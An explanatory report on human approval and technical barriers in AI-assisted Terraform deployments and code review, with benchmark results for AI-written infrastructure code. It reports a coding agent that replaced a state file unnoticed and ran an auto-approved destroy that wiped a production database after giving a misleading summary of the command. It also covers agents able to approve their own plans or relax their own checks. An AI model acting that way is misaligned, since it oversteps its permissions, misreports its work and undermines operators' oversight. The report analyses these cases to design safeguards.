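# Human approval in AI-assisted infrastructure deployment and code review

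## How code and infrastructure changes reach production

In software engineering, human approval is the requirement that a named person agree to a change before it takes effect. Organisations usually require it at two points: before new code is merged into the team's shared codebase, and before a change to servers, databases or networks goes live. These practices developed when people wrote nearly every change. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write changes and run commands over many steps, now write a large share of them. Review agents, which are AI systems that check proposed changes for faults, often read the changes before any person does.

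### The path of one change

Suppose a team keeps its customers' orders in a database on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The disk is filling up, and the team wants to expand it from 100 to 200 gigabytes. Someone could do this by hand in a web console, but many teams use infrastructure as code. They describe the servers, networks, databases and permissions they want in text files, and a tool creates or changes the real resources to match. HashiCorp's Terraform is one such tool. In the team's Terraform files, the disk size is a single number, so the whole edit is changing 100 to 200.

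An engineer or a coding agent edits the files on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared files unchanged. Automated tests then check that the files are well formed and follow the organisation's rules. Next, the author opens a pull request, which submits the change for review (Meta calls this a diff).

A reviewer can learn little from one changed number, so the team attaches a plan, Terraform's preview of what it would create, change or destroy. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform reads the current condition of the real resources, compares it with the files, and proposes actions to make the two match, without carrying them out. For the database, the preview should end with a count of one resource to change and none to destroy. If the count shows one to add and one to destroy, Terraform would delete the database and build a new one, which the reviewer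 could not have learned from the edit alone.

The reviewer also has to consider timing, because a correct change can still interrupt service. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* describes teams that hold back such a change until they can schedule a maintenance window. Once the reviewer approves, somebody merges the pull request into the shared code. In this team's process, the disk is still at 100 gigabytes after the merge, because merging has changed only text.

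Before changing any infrastructure, Terraform makes a second plan, which may differ from the one the reviewer saw. For example, the reviewed plan might grow a disk from 100 to 200 gigabytes. If a colleague then enlarges the disk to 250 by hand during an emergency, the second plan would shrink it to 200. HashiCorp therefore advises teams to read the final plan as well. Terraform can also save a plan to a file and later execute exactly that file. According to HashiCorp, this guarantees that the changes match the ones the team approved, even if the deployment runs later or on another machine.

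Terraform makes changes to infrastructure in a step called apply. By default, it shows the plan and continues only if the user types "yes". HashiCorp's *Command: apply* describes an option that skips this prompt. HashiCorp recommends that teams using the option first make sure nobody can change the infrastructure any other way, because Terraform would then apply unexpected changes without asking for approval.

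Careful teams release a change gradually. With ordinary software, they can send a new version to a small share of servers or users first, but they can't enlarge a single disk for only some of its customers. AWS's *Modifying an Amazon RDS DB instance* recommends trying any change on a test database before changing the production database, which real customers use. This gives weaker protection than a gradual release.

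The team then watches the storage change as it runs. The application should keep running throughout, because in *Amazon RDS now supports up to four storage modifications in 24 hours* (2026) AWS promises storage changes without downtime. However, AWS warns that a storage modification cannot be canceled once it has started.

If a change turns out badly, the last step is to revert it by undoing the merged edit, which here means changing 200 back to 100. This corrects the files within minutes, but the disk stays at its larger size. AWS's *Scaling up DB instance storage* states that a volume's storage cannot be reduced once allocated. To get a smaller disk, the team must either use what AWS calls a blue/green deployment, which prepares a second copy of the database and then switches over to it, or build a new, smaller database and move the data across, as AWS's *How do I reduce the storage size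 and cost* sets out. Undoing a one-number change that took an afternoon may therefore require a small project.

### Why infrastructure is different

Ordinary application code follows much the same route. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change at Meta typically passes peer review, automated tests and a staged release, after which engineers watch the logs and roll back quickly if something looks wrong. Rolling back works well for application code because the fault is in the program, and the previous version still exists. However, it does not always undo the damage. For example, if a faulty program has spent an hour writing wrong prices into a database, those prices remain after the rollback.

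Reverting an infrastructure change often doesn't undo its effects, because the files act on live resources. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, point out that an applied infrastructure change can open a network path, grant a permission or start up costly machines. Reverting the text may close the path again, but it doesn't address any intrusion that happened while the path was open.

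Deletion is the hardest case, and it depends on Terraform's state file, which reviewers rarely look at. The file records which real resources Terraform manages and which entry in the team's files each one belongs to. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of an entry named "foo" that stands for an AWS server with a particular ID. Without the state file, Terraform could not match the entry to the server.

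The record also means that deleting text from the files can destroy a real resource. If somebody removes the database's entry, perhaps while tidying up, Terraform finds the database in its record but not in the files, and plans to destroy it. Restoring deleted code in an ordinary program brings the function back, but restoring the database's entry after an apply makes Terraform build a new, empty database. The orders can then be recovered only from a backup, if one survived.

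A plan is therefore only as accurate as the state file it is based on. By default, Terraform stores this file in the folder where it runs, so two colleagues on separate laptops can have different records of the same infrastructure. HashiCorp recommends a shared copy with a lock, so that two people cannot run Terraform on it at once. In large organisations, checking every resource with the cloud provider takes too long, so many of them set Terraform to skip the check and rely on the state file. HashiCorp warns in its documentation that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect, so a reviewer who reads it carefully can still approve changes that will not happen as described.

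### Approval and its neighbours

Approval, in the strict sense, is a named person's decision without which a step cannot go ahead. The database change needs two such decisions. The reviewer's approval lets the text merge, and the typed "yes" lets the disk grow. The first is based on an early plan and the second on the final one, and a team can automate either while keeping the other. A person who clicks "approve" without reading has still approved under this definition, because the step could not go ahead without their decision.

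Several other arrangements involve a person in a change without giving them this power. The weakest is notification. Researchers at Microsoft watched a developer add a team's mailing list to a review as an "optional" reviewer, just so everyone would hear about the change before it went in. None of them had to approve it.

Monitoring is stronger when the person can stop the change, even though it starts without their consent. HashiCorp describes teams gathering around the log while an apply runs. How much this helps depends on whether the change can be stopped and whether there is time to do it. The growing disk can't be stopped, but a rollout that reaches one server in a hundred and then pauses for an hour gives the person a much better chance to stop it before it reaches the rest.

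Auditing takes place after changes have been deployed. An auditor might find that one of last week's changes opened a database to the internet, and have the rule corrected. The correction protects later changes but can only limit the damage from the one already made.

In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (2026), Kief Morris of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks distinguishes people "in the loop", who inspect what an agent produces, from people "on the loop", who improve the specifications, checks and guidance that steer the agent. Someone on the loop might decide that Terraform may apply any plan that only enlarges a disk, up to 500 gigabytes, without further approval. Changes made under that rule then go through without anyone approving them individually. Morris favours this arrangement because agents produce code faster than people can inspect it. Morris argues from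 experience rather than measurement, and grants that human judgement is still better than the models' in many situations.

### What review is for

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), an account of practice on the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, describes review as a way both to find and fix problems before they ship and to spread an understanding of the code across the team. Taking a person out of a review therefore removes a way of spreading that understanding as well as a check for faults.

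The best-known evidence on what code review finds comes from code that people wrote. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) describes reviewing at Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 employees as they worked on reviews, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most common top reason for reviewing, given by 44% of managers and 44% of programmers. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned a defect, while 29% proposed improvements such as clearer or shorter code. Most of the defects were small logic errors, and five of the 570 comments dealt with security.

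Counting comments is a rough measure, since one comment that prevents an outage is worth more than many about naming. But the interviews support the same conclusion and suggest a reason for it. Reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and they rated finding defects as the task that needs the most understanding. Of the surveyed programmers, 91% said unfamiliar files take them longer to review. Reviewers thus need knowledge of the system to review well, and they also gain it by reviewing. All but one of the interviewees named learning as a reason to review, although only 12 of the 570 comments were explicitly about passing on knowledge. Much of the learning presumably happens through reading, which produces no comments.

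If a team handed review to an agent that found every fault, the team could still end up with nobody who understands the database well enough to judge a plan when something unusual appears in it.

### The growth in changes

Organisations are nevertheless handing code review over to AI, mainly because of the volume of code. At Meta, the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51% in a year, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to coding agents. The average change submitted by a person also grew to about twice as many significant lines. If both figures describe the same body of work, each developer now sends out roughly three times as much code for review. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

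Anthropic reports much steeper growth, from an average of around 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September (Anthropic, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the company's chart, describes it in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) as showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. "Over 30,000" therefore looks more like the busiest day than a typical one. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the level in May, and reading that many changes at five minutes each would fill the working day of about 180 people.

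Both companies build AI coding tools, and Anthropic also sells them, so neither is typical. Honeycomb, a much smaller company that makes software monitoring tools, went from about 30 merges on a peak weekday in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. A team can still read 74 changes a day, but the added work is noticeable.

Agents started writing infrastructure code later than other code, but their use there is catching up. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, Barrak and colleagues counted fewer than 100 agent-written infrastructure pull requests a month before May 2025. In May 2026 they counted 8,057, about 23% of that month's 35,400 infrastructure pull requests. They identified agents by their accounts and signatures and counted all other pull requests as human, so the true share is probably higher.

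No organisation can hire reviewers at these rates, so each must choose what its people review. Which steps of deployment and review should still require a person's approval? Do people who approve machine-written changes catch the faults in them? How do organisations decide when a machine must hand work to a person, and who is responsible for the result?

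## Which deployment steps need a person's approval

Every approval takes someone's time and delays a change, so a team has to choose which steps justify the delay. The choice depends mainly on whether the step is reversible, how far a mistake would spread, whether the step gives anyone new powers, and whether its effect is visible in advance.

### Four properties of a step

Reversibility is how completely, how quickly and at what cost the team can undo a step. For example, AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that a team can restore a deleted database from a final snapshot, a full copy that AWS makes at deletion if the team asks for one. If the team has only an older copy, it loses everything written since. If it has no copy, AWS advises contacting AWS support immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days.

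Reach is how many systems and users, and how much data, a faulty change can affect. It depends on the state file and credentials the command uses, so the size of the edit doesn't reliably predict it. The two-word command "terraform destroy" deletes every resource that Terraform manages in the current workspace.

A step widens permissions if it lets a person, program or agent do something they couldn't do before. It may do no immediate harm, but it means that any later mistake, or any intruder who takes over the account, can do more damage. It therefore deserves attention even when the change is easy to reverse.

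Foreseeability is whether somebody can see a step's effect before it happens. Terraform's plan shows the effects of most changes to resources in advance. It doesn't show the effects of scripts that a team can have Terraform run on a new server, because Terraform cannot predictably model what those scripts do, as HashiCorp warns.

How much protection a step needs depends on its reversibility, reach and permissions. Approval can provide that protection only if the step's effects are foreseeable. If nobody can tell what a step will do, the approver has nothing to judge, so approval adds delay but little safety. The team then needs another protection, such as a backup or a gradual release.

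### The steps one by one

For a team that uses Terraform, the four properties suggest roughly this allocation:

| Step | Can the team undo it? | Reach of a mistake | New permissions? | Effect visible beforehand? | A person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files on a branch | Yes, at once | None yet | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Plan | Nothing to undo, unless secrets leak | Small | No | Yes | Not needed if the credentials are read-only |
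| Merge | The text, yes; a deployment it starts, perhaps not | Whatever the merge starts | Possibly | Partly | Needed if it starts a production deployment |
| Apply | Depends on the plan | The resources in the plan | Possibly | Mostly, in the final plan | Needed in production, except for changes that a rule already allows |
| Changing the state file | Yes, if old versions exist | Everything the file lists | No | Only in the next plan | Needed, followed by a new plan |
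| Changing permissions | The rule, yes; what someone did with it, no | Everything the permission opens | Yes | The rule, yes; its use, no | Needed |
| Data migration | Only from a copy | Everyone who uses the data | Usually not | Only through a rehearsal | Needed, after the rehearsal |
| Destroy | Only from backups | Everything the state file lists | No | Yes, in the destroy plan | Needed, on the printed plan |
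| Emergency repair | Varies | Often large | Often, for a while | Poorly | The engineer on duty decides; a colleague reviews afterwards |

A plan changes no resources, but it can expose secrets. A saved plan file contains a full copy of the configuration, including any passwords in it. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* also warns that if a team passes secrets to the plans it runs automatically on pull requests, anyone who can open a pull request can discover them. Keeping secrets out of those plans and giving them read-only credentials addresses this risk more directly than having a person approve each plan.

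Changes to Terraform's state file are easy to overlook because they don't immediately affect the live system. But replacing the file changes which resources Terraform manages, so a command that would have removed three test servers may now remove the production database. The safe order is to change the file, make a new plan, and have a person read that plan before anything else runs.

A data migration rewrites or moves stored data, for example by splitting a column of full names into first and last names. A Terraform plan doesn't show what happens to the data inside a database. The programmer Adron Hall notes in *AI code quality* (2026) that a migration can pass on a developer's machine and then lock a table under production load, which would leave the application waiting. Hall recommends a separate authorization and a recovery rehearsal for any deployment that alters persistent data. The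 rehearsal shows the approver how long the migration took on a realistic copy and whether the team could restore the old data.

Emergency repairs don't fit the usual order of approval before change, because the damage grows while the team looks for an approver. The engineer on duty may have to enlarge a disk by hand or shut down a malfunctioning service within minutes. A colleague can still check the repair afterwards and update the Terraform files to match, since the next `terraform apply` may otherwise reverse it.

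### A one-line edit that replaces a database

The apply row of the table is the hardest to settle because two applies that look alike in code review can have very different effects. Suppose the team with the order database decides to encrypt it, and an engineer or an agent adds one line to the Terraform files, `storage_encrypted = true`. A reviewer who reads only the edit would probably approve it because it looks like an improvement.

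However, AWS can encrypt one of these databases only when creating it, according to AWS's *Encrypt an existing Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL DB instance*. Terraform therefore cannot turn on encryption in place and plans to replace the database. The plan marks the encryption setting with "forces replacement" and ends with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy." HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows a plan of the same form for a harmless practice resource. The count is easy to misread because the team has one database both before and after the apply.

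By default, Terraform destroys the old object before creating the new one, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. The team would end up with an encrypted database containing no orders.

A user asked for help with this on HashiCorp's forum, in the thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*. The user's file set `prevent_destroy`, so Terraform stopped and reported that the plan would destroy the database. The file also turned on AWS's own deletion protection. But it turned off the final snapshot, so if somebody had removed both protections and typed "yes", the deletion would have left no final copy. The safe route is to build an encrypted copy and move the data across. AWS's guide to doing so is written for readers who have already used its data migration service, which suggests that changing that one line safely takes considerable work.

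Terraform can also write the plan in a machine-readable format, where a replacement appears as a delete followed by a create, along with the reason that Terraform cannot update the resource. A short program can then hold every plan that deletes a database until a person has read it, however small the edit. For infrastructure, a planned deletion is a much better trigger for approval than the number of changed lines.

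### Approving the plan that will run

Reading the plan protects the database only if Terraform then carries out the same plan. Suppose a reviewer approves a plan that only enlarges the disk, and a colleague then merges the encryption line. If somebody runs apply without passing it the approved plan, Terraform makes a new plan that includes both changes. If the command also includes the option to skip the confirmation prompt, Terraform will try to replace the database without asking for approval. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* states that the option covers destructive operations such as deletion.

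HashiCorp recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time. Two plans made from the same state file don't account for each other's changes, so once one runs, the other is invalid and someone has to regenerate and reread it. Teams that allow several plans at once need a pipeline that ties each approval to its own plan, so that the apply step cannot run a later one by mistake.

Saving a Terraform plan to a file and applying that file ensures that the changes match the plan, but it doesn't prove that anybody read the plan. When someone passes a saved plan to the apply command, Terraform treats that as approval and doesn't prompt for confirmation. An agent that can run the command can therefore approve its own plan. A team that wants a person to decide has to enforce this outside Terraform's prompt, for example by keeping the production credentials in a deployment system that waits for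 a named reviewer's approval.

### The argument for approval

The argument for having a person approve the apply step is that some infrastructure changes cause irreversible harm, the plan shows that harm before it happens, and a person who reads the plan will notice it. If all three claims are true, approval prevents irreversible harm.

Some harm is irreversible. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, deleting a database also deletes its automated backups, which customers cannot then recover, although manual snapshots survive. Customers can choose to keep the automated backups, and AWS support staff may be able to recover a deleted database, but a team shouldn't rely on a recovery that AWS describes only as possible.

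The plan shows some kinds of harm more clearly than others. It clearly shows which resources will be deleted or replaced, provided the state file is right. It also shows a new firewall rule, but not who will connect through it. The plan describes the change to each resource rather than the effect on customers, so a reader has to know, for example, which server handles payments.

The claim that a person will notice is the least certain. Encore, which sells a deployment platform, argues in *How to Let AI Agents Deploy Safely to AWS or GCP* (2026) that nobody reads generated Terraform closely at the speed agents produce it. It cites a survey of 406 infrastructure decision-makers by Spacelift, which also sells infrastructure tools. In that survey, 78% said they don't thoroughly check the infrastructure code AI writes for them, and one in three would put such code into production without review.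 These answers suggest that many plans go unread, but they don't measure what people miss when they do read plans, or how often AI-written configuration is wrong.

DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, studied older procedures in which people outside the team, such as a committee or a senior manager, formally approve changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that such approval is associated with fewer failed changes, and finds that it harms delivery performance. Outsiders often lack the knowledge of the system that Bacchelli and Bird found reviewers need, so we can infer little from these results about approval by a colleague who knows the database and reads a plan to delete it. The results are still a reason not to add approvers merely for their seniority.

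Some organisations have less choice about whether a person must approve a change. DORA notes that regulations commonly require segregation of duties, which means someone other than the author must approve a change so that no individual controls it from end to end. These organisations still have to decide what the approver should read.

### The deletion of DataTalks.Club

On 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production system of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers online data courses. The agent was working for Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site. He described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

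He was moving a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate, and he overruled it.

At about ten in the evening he let the agent run plan and then apply. He soon saw it creating a long list of resources, which made no sense because the platform already existed. He stopped the agent and asked why. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the platform and had started to build everything again. He cancelled the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

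Grigorev then told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it as a reference for telling new resources from old ones. The agent unpacked the archive and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the whole course platform.

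The agent then reported that it could not finish the job that way and would run "terraform destroy" instead. It called this cleaner and simpler because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and didn't stop it. At about eleven, Terraform deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers. His timeline describes an auto-approve command, so the deletion did not require anyone to type "yes".

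The automated snapshots were gone too. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table of student answers held 1,943,200 rows, and the platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings.

Most of these details come only from Grigorev. Nolan's (2026) *Fortune* report, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, adds comments from him but no independent reconstruction, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* draws on his post and one news article. Still, he calls the incident his own fault, so he had little to gain from this version of events.

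Reading the plan before the first apply would probably have prevented the whole chain of events. The plan was to create a platform that Grigorev knew already existed, and he recognised the problem as soon as he looked at the list, but the apply was already running by then. This supports the claim that a person who knows the system can notice a surprising plan.

Grigorev did agree to the destroy in a loose sense. He read the agent's explanation, found it reasonable and let the command run, but the explanation no longer matched what the command would do. A destroy plan made from the restored state file would have listed the production database among the resources to delete. He would have had a good chance of spotting it, although he might have missed it late at night, when he was expecting a list of deletions. An agent's summary of a command therefore cannot replace the plan.

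Approval would have helped less with the state file. The agent replaced it on a laptop while unpacking an archive, outside any pull request or plan, so no usual approval step covered it. Approval also wouldn't have helped with the decision to combine the two projects, since the person in charge made it himself, against the agent's advice.

### Barriers that do not depend on attention

Several technical barriers would have protected the data even if Grigorev had approved everything. The simplest is deletion protection, a setting that makes AWS refuse to delete a database until somebody switches it off. AWS turns it on by default for databases created in its web console, but teams that use Terraform have to turn it on themselves. The rest of the platform could still have been deleted, but that matters less because Grigorev rebuilt those parts with Terraform fairly quickly while he waited for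 the database.

Terraform's prevent_destroy setting stopped the replacement in the forum user's case, and it also blocks the destroy command. But it is in the same files the agent edits. If somebody removes the database's whole entry, the setting is removed too, and Terraform destroys the database at the next apply. HashiCorp advises using the setting sparingly because it makes some legitimate changes impossible to apply.

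An agent with broad credentials can switch off either protection, so its credentials matter more than any single setting. An agent that drafts changes doesn't need permission to delete a production database or alter its protection. HashiCorp's description of how agents should work with its paid service, HCP Terraform, goes further and gives the agent no cloud credentials. Instead, each run receives a short-lived credential for one account, which the service revokes when the run ends. Excess permissions are a familiar cause of trouble. Amazon, for example, blamed misconfigured access controls for an interruption that news reports linked to its Kiro coding tool.

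Separate accounts limit reach in a similar way. If AI Shipping Labs had had its own AWS account and credentials, a destroy command for that site could not have affected the courses. Grigorev's saving of $5 to $10 a month did not justify the risk to two and a half years of coursework. Hall describes a comparable case from 2025, when an agent made by Replit, which sells an AI coding platform, deleted data from a user's application database. Replit had not separated development data enough from production data. It restored the data and then made separate databases the default.

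Backups are the last resort, so they have to survive whatever destroys the original. Grigorev had assumed his daily snapshots would, but AWS deleted them along with the database. He has since added copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that it works. The job then stops the new database but keeps it until the next night's copy is ready. This tests whether he can restore a backup, which he had never fully done before the loss.

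Policy as code can catch a dangerous plan. On HashiCorp's paid service, a mandatory policy runs between the plan and apply steps and stops the run if the plan breaks a rule, such as one against deleting databases. An advisory policy only warns. An agent without special rights cannot override a mandatory policy. But the policy checks only deployments that go through it, and Grigorev's agent ran Terraform on his own computer. A mandatory policy would have helped him only if the agent had lacked the credentials to bypass it.

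Grigorev combined barriers with approval. Agents no longer execute Terraform commands, and he now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself. This seems sensible for one person with a small platform. The barriers would matter more in a company with thousands of changes a week, because they work equally well however many changes there are.

### An outage that no approver would have stopped

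Approval also relies on some single step looking wrong. AWS's DynamoDB database service failed in October 2025 without such a step. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* traces the failure to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order. No AI agent played a part in the cause AWS published.

Customers' programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet directory that translates names into machines' numeric addresses. AWS keeps the directory up to date automatically. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new list of addresses, which AWS calls a plan, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

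On the night of 19 October, one Enactor ran into unusual delays. While it retried, the Planner produced many newer lists. A second Enactor applied one of these everywhere and then began its routine clean-up, which deletes lists much older than the current one. At that moment the slow Enactor, whose check had passed long before, wrote its old list over the new one at the service's main address. The clean-up then deleted the old list, which left the directory entry for DynamoDB in that region empty. The deletion also blocked all further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair the directory by hand.

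A person approving each of these steps would have had good reason to agree every time, because the fault lay in the timing between the steps. The old list was correct when the Planner made it, the Enactor's check was correct when it ran, and the list that the clean-up removed really was many generations out of date. Services like DynamoDB also maintain hundreds of thousands of these records, far too many for people to approve each update.

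The fault closely resembles the outdated Terraform plan. In both, a person or a program checks a change, and the system later acts on a result that is no longer true. A better-informed approver doesn't fix this. The check has to happen at the moment of the change, or a lock has to prevent other changes in between.

The recovery still depended on people. Engineers identified the directory as the source within 50 minutes and restored it by 2:25 a.m. By then the system that starts new servers had such a large backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this. The engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting machines selectively. Later that morning they switched off an automatic safety mechanism that was taking working capacity out of service. Full recovery took until the afternoon, and heise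 online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messenger Signal was among the services down for hours. Decisions like these need experienced people with the authority to act at once, because waiting in a queue for approval would have delayed them.

AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect lists. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit reduces how far a failure can spread, even when nobody anticipated the cause. The messaging company Slack has made similar investments. Slack's *Deploy safety* lists earlier detection, faster repair and boundaries between systems among its aims.

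### Three positions on where approval belongs

HashiCorp wants a person to approve each production apply. It writes of agents, "The agent can propose. It should not decide." Its documentation strongly recommends manual review of production plans and reserves automatic approval for non-critical infrastructure. AWS's DevOps Agent checks changes before developers merge them, but InfoQ (2026) reports that a person must still approve the code before it reaches production. Both companies sell these tools, and HashiCorp's paid service includes the approval screen.

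Approval at this point lets the approver see the final plan, including anything that changed after the merge. The main weakness is the volume of requests. If every enlarged disk and renamed label needs a decision, people may start to approve repeated requests without reading them, and could miss a plan that deletes a database.

Encore puts the main approval at the merge. A person first tries out the change in a running test environment, and deployment follows the merge automatically. For production, Encore recommends a second approval whenever a deployment creates, changes or deletes infrastructure, while ordinary code goes out without one. AWS's *Automate the entire deployment process* takes a similar approach, treating manual approval as an optional exception in an otherwise automatic process. Encore's advice to keep agents away from hand-written Terraform also favours the product it sells,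 which works out the infrastructure from application code.

For Terraform users, the two positions differ little on when a person must approve, because any apply that affects real resources creates, changes or deletes infrastructure, which Encore's second approval would also cover. They differ more on what the person should read. Encore wants the same input always to produce the same plan, so that a reviewer can judge a change from a short edit. The encryption line is just as predictable, since it forces a replacement every time, but a reviewer who doesn't already know that rule still needs to see the plan.

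Morris, whose employer Thoughtworks sells consulting rather than a deployment platform, thinks people should stop working on individual changes. When an agent produces something wrong, they should improve the specifications, checks and instructions behind it instead of correcting the result. Grigorev's response combines both approaches. He reads each plan himself, which puts him in the loop, and he has a nightly restore test, which is work on the loop and protects him even if he reads a plan carelessly. The DynamoDB outage also supports Morris's view, since only better automation could have prevented it.

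A check can catch only failures that somebody has foreseen. Grigorev, for example, added deletion protection after the database had been deleted. Until a team has learned which of its changes are dangerous, a person who might notice an odd plan is a useful defence. None of the three proponents reports how many harmful changes its arrangement stops, so the choice between the arrangements rests on reasoning and on cases like these.

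The cases favour combining barriers, human approval and rules. Barriers should come first wherever a mistake could destroy data, because they work even when the approver is tired or wrong. A person should then approve the final plan if it deletes or replaces something that holds data, widens permissions or affects many systems at once. Rules can allow the remaining applies, like the earlier rule that lets disks grow up to 500 gigabytes.

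Under this arrangement, changing the rules becomes one of the riskiest steps. Morris expects that agents will eventually recommend improvements to their own checks and score them for risk, cost and benefit, and that improvements with certain scores will be approved automatically. Automatic approval is harmless for a rule about code formatting, but an agent that can relax the rule against deleting databases effectively has permission to delete them. A person should approve that change, even if nobody approves individual applies any more.

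## What AI agents get wrong in infrastructure code

Before a team lets some changes through without human approval, it needs to know which changes AI agents tend to get wrong and whether an automated check would catch those mistakes. Published success rates range from under 20% to over 90%. Models have improved quickly, which explains part of the spread, but researchers also count different things as success.

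### Five meanings of "correct"

Suppose a team asks an agent for a new database that only the shop's own servers can reach, with backups kept for 14 days. The agent's Terraform files include these two settings:

```
backup_retention_period = 1
cidr_ipv4               = "0.0.0.0/0"
```

One setting in the configuration keeps database backups for one day, and another, in a firewall rule, allows connections from every address on the internet. Terraform accepts the files and produces a plan, and AWS creates everything in it, but the configuration isn't what the team asked for and it isn't secure.

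| Meaning of "correct" | A typical failure | A check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | A setting that AWS's resources don't have | `terraform validate` |
| It yields a plan | A variable without a value | `terraform plan` |
| It deploys | A reference to an outdated machine image | A trial deployment in a test account |
| It does what was asked | Backups for one day instead of 14 | A test or policy written from the request |
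| It is secure | A database port open to the internet | A security scanner such as Checkov or Trivy |

A scanner would flag the firewall rule, because an open database port is nearly always a mistake, but it wouldn't flag the backups, because the 14-day figure appears only in the request. To catch that failure automatically, somebody has to turn the request into a test, and few teams will do that for a small change.

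*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of research on AI-written software, notes that AI-generated templates may open network access or grant excessive permissions even when the user explicitly asked for secure settings.

### Benchmarks of generated configurations

The lowest figures come from IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark in which a model writes Terraform files from a description. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 19% of the tasks, while models scored over 80% on general programming benchmarks.

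Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, reran the benchmark's 458 tasks and found that the benchmark was part of the problem, since only 59% of its own reference solutions produced a plan. After they corrected the faulty scripts and replaced AWS with a local emulator, the success rate without further help was still only 27.1%. Supplying structured information about Terraform's resources, including the dependencies between them, raised overall success to 62.6%, with 75.3% of configurations technically valid.

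Many of the failures therefore came from gaps in knowledge that an agent can fill by looking things up. Models improved less at matching the user's intent, and Nekrasov and colleagues conclude that they can become proficient "coders" while remaining limited "architects".

In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) updated 186 of these tasks and tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, which solved 62.4% at the first attempt without documentation. GPT-4o solved 41.4% under the same conditions, 70.4% when it could consult documentation, and 84.4% when it could also retry up to three times with the checkers' error messages. Agents in ordinary use can usually do both, so the higher figures are closer to practice. Jouini didn't give GPT-5.4 the same help.

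After those retries, GPT-4o still failed 29 tasks, 14 of them because the configuration violated the policy that encoded the request. Jouini then gave the model the policy text, and 11 of the 14 passed. Many of these policies required a particular label, such as "example", that the task description didn't include. These failures are little evidence of the model's ability, but the same thing can happen in a company whose naming or security rules aren't in the agent's instructions.

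Tasks about access permissions were the weakest group. GPT-4o solved 56% of them with retries, and 72% even when it could read the policy.

These Terraform benchmarks stop at the plan, so they miss failures that appear only when AWS tries to create the resources. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) deployed the templates from 153 tasks to a real AWS account. The templates were written for CloudFormation, AWS's own counterpart to Terraform, and 42.7% of those that passed the syntax checks failed to deploy.

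Error messages also helped a great deal here. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced a deployable template for 30.2% of tasks at the first attempt and for 95.5% within 15 rounds of feedback. But across six models, an average of only 25.2% of the final templates for 51 tasks contained all the resources and settings the user had asked for. AWS reports an error when a machine image doesn't exist, but not when backups expire too soon, so an agent that works from error messages gets no signal that it has misread the request.

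Most real infrastructure work changes existing code. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon et al., 2026) tested models on 100 edits to code written with AWS's Cloud Development Kit, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in an ordinary programming language. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% of the edits in a single attempt but passed 53.1% of the individual tests. Many of its failed edits were therefore partly right, and a reviewer can easily mistake such an edit for a finished one.

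The paper appeared in June 2026, but all 20 models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, as do those Zhang and colleagues tested, so their success rates are not a reliable estimate of how often current agents fail. The gap between code that deploys and code that does what was asked is more likely to last, because better knowledge of AWS doesn't reveal requirements that nobody wrote down.

### Agents on running systems

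The most recent results concern repairing live systems rather than writing Terraform. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, such as recovering crashed machines and correcting settings that had drifted. Each agent had full administrator rights and typically 30 minutes. The best combination averaged 89.2% over three attempts at each task and completed 77.8% of attempts perfectly.

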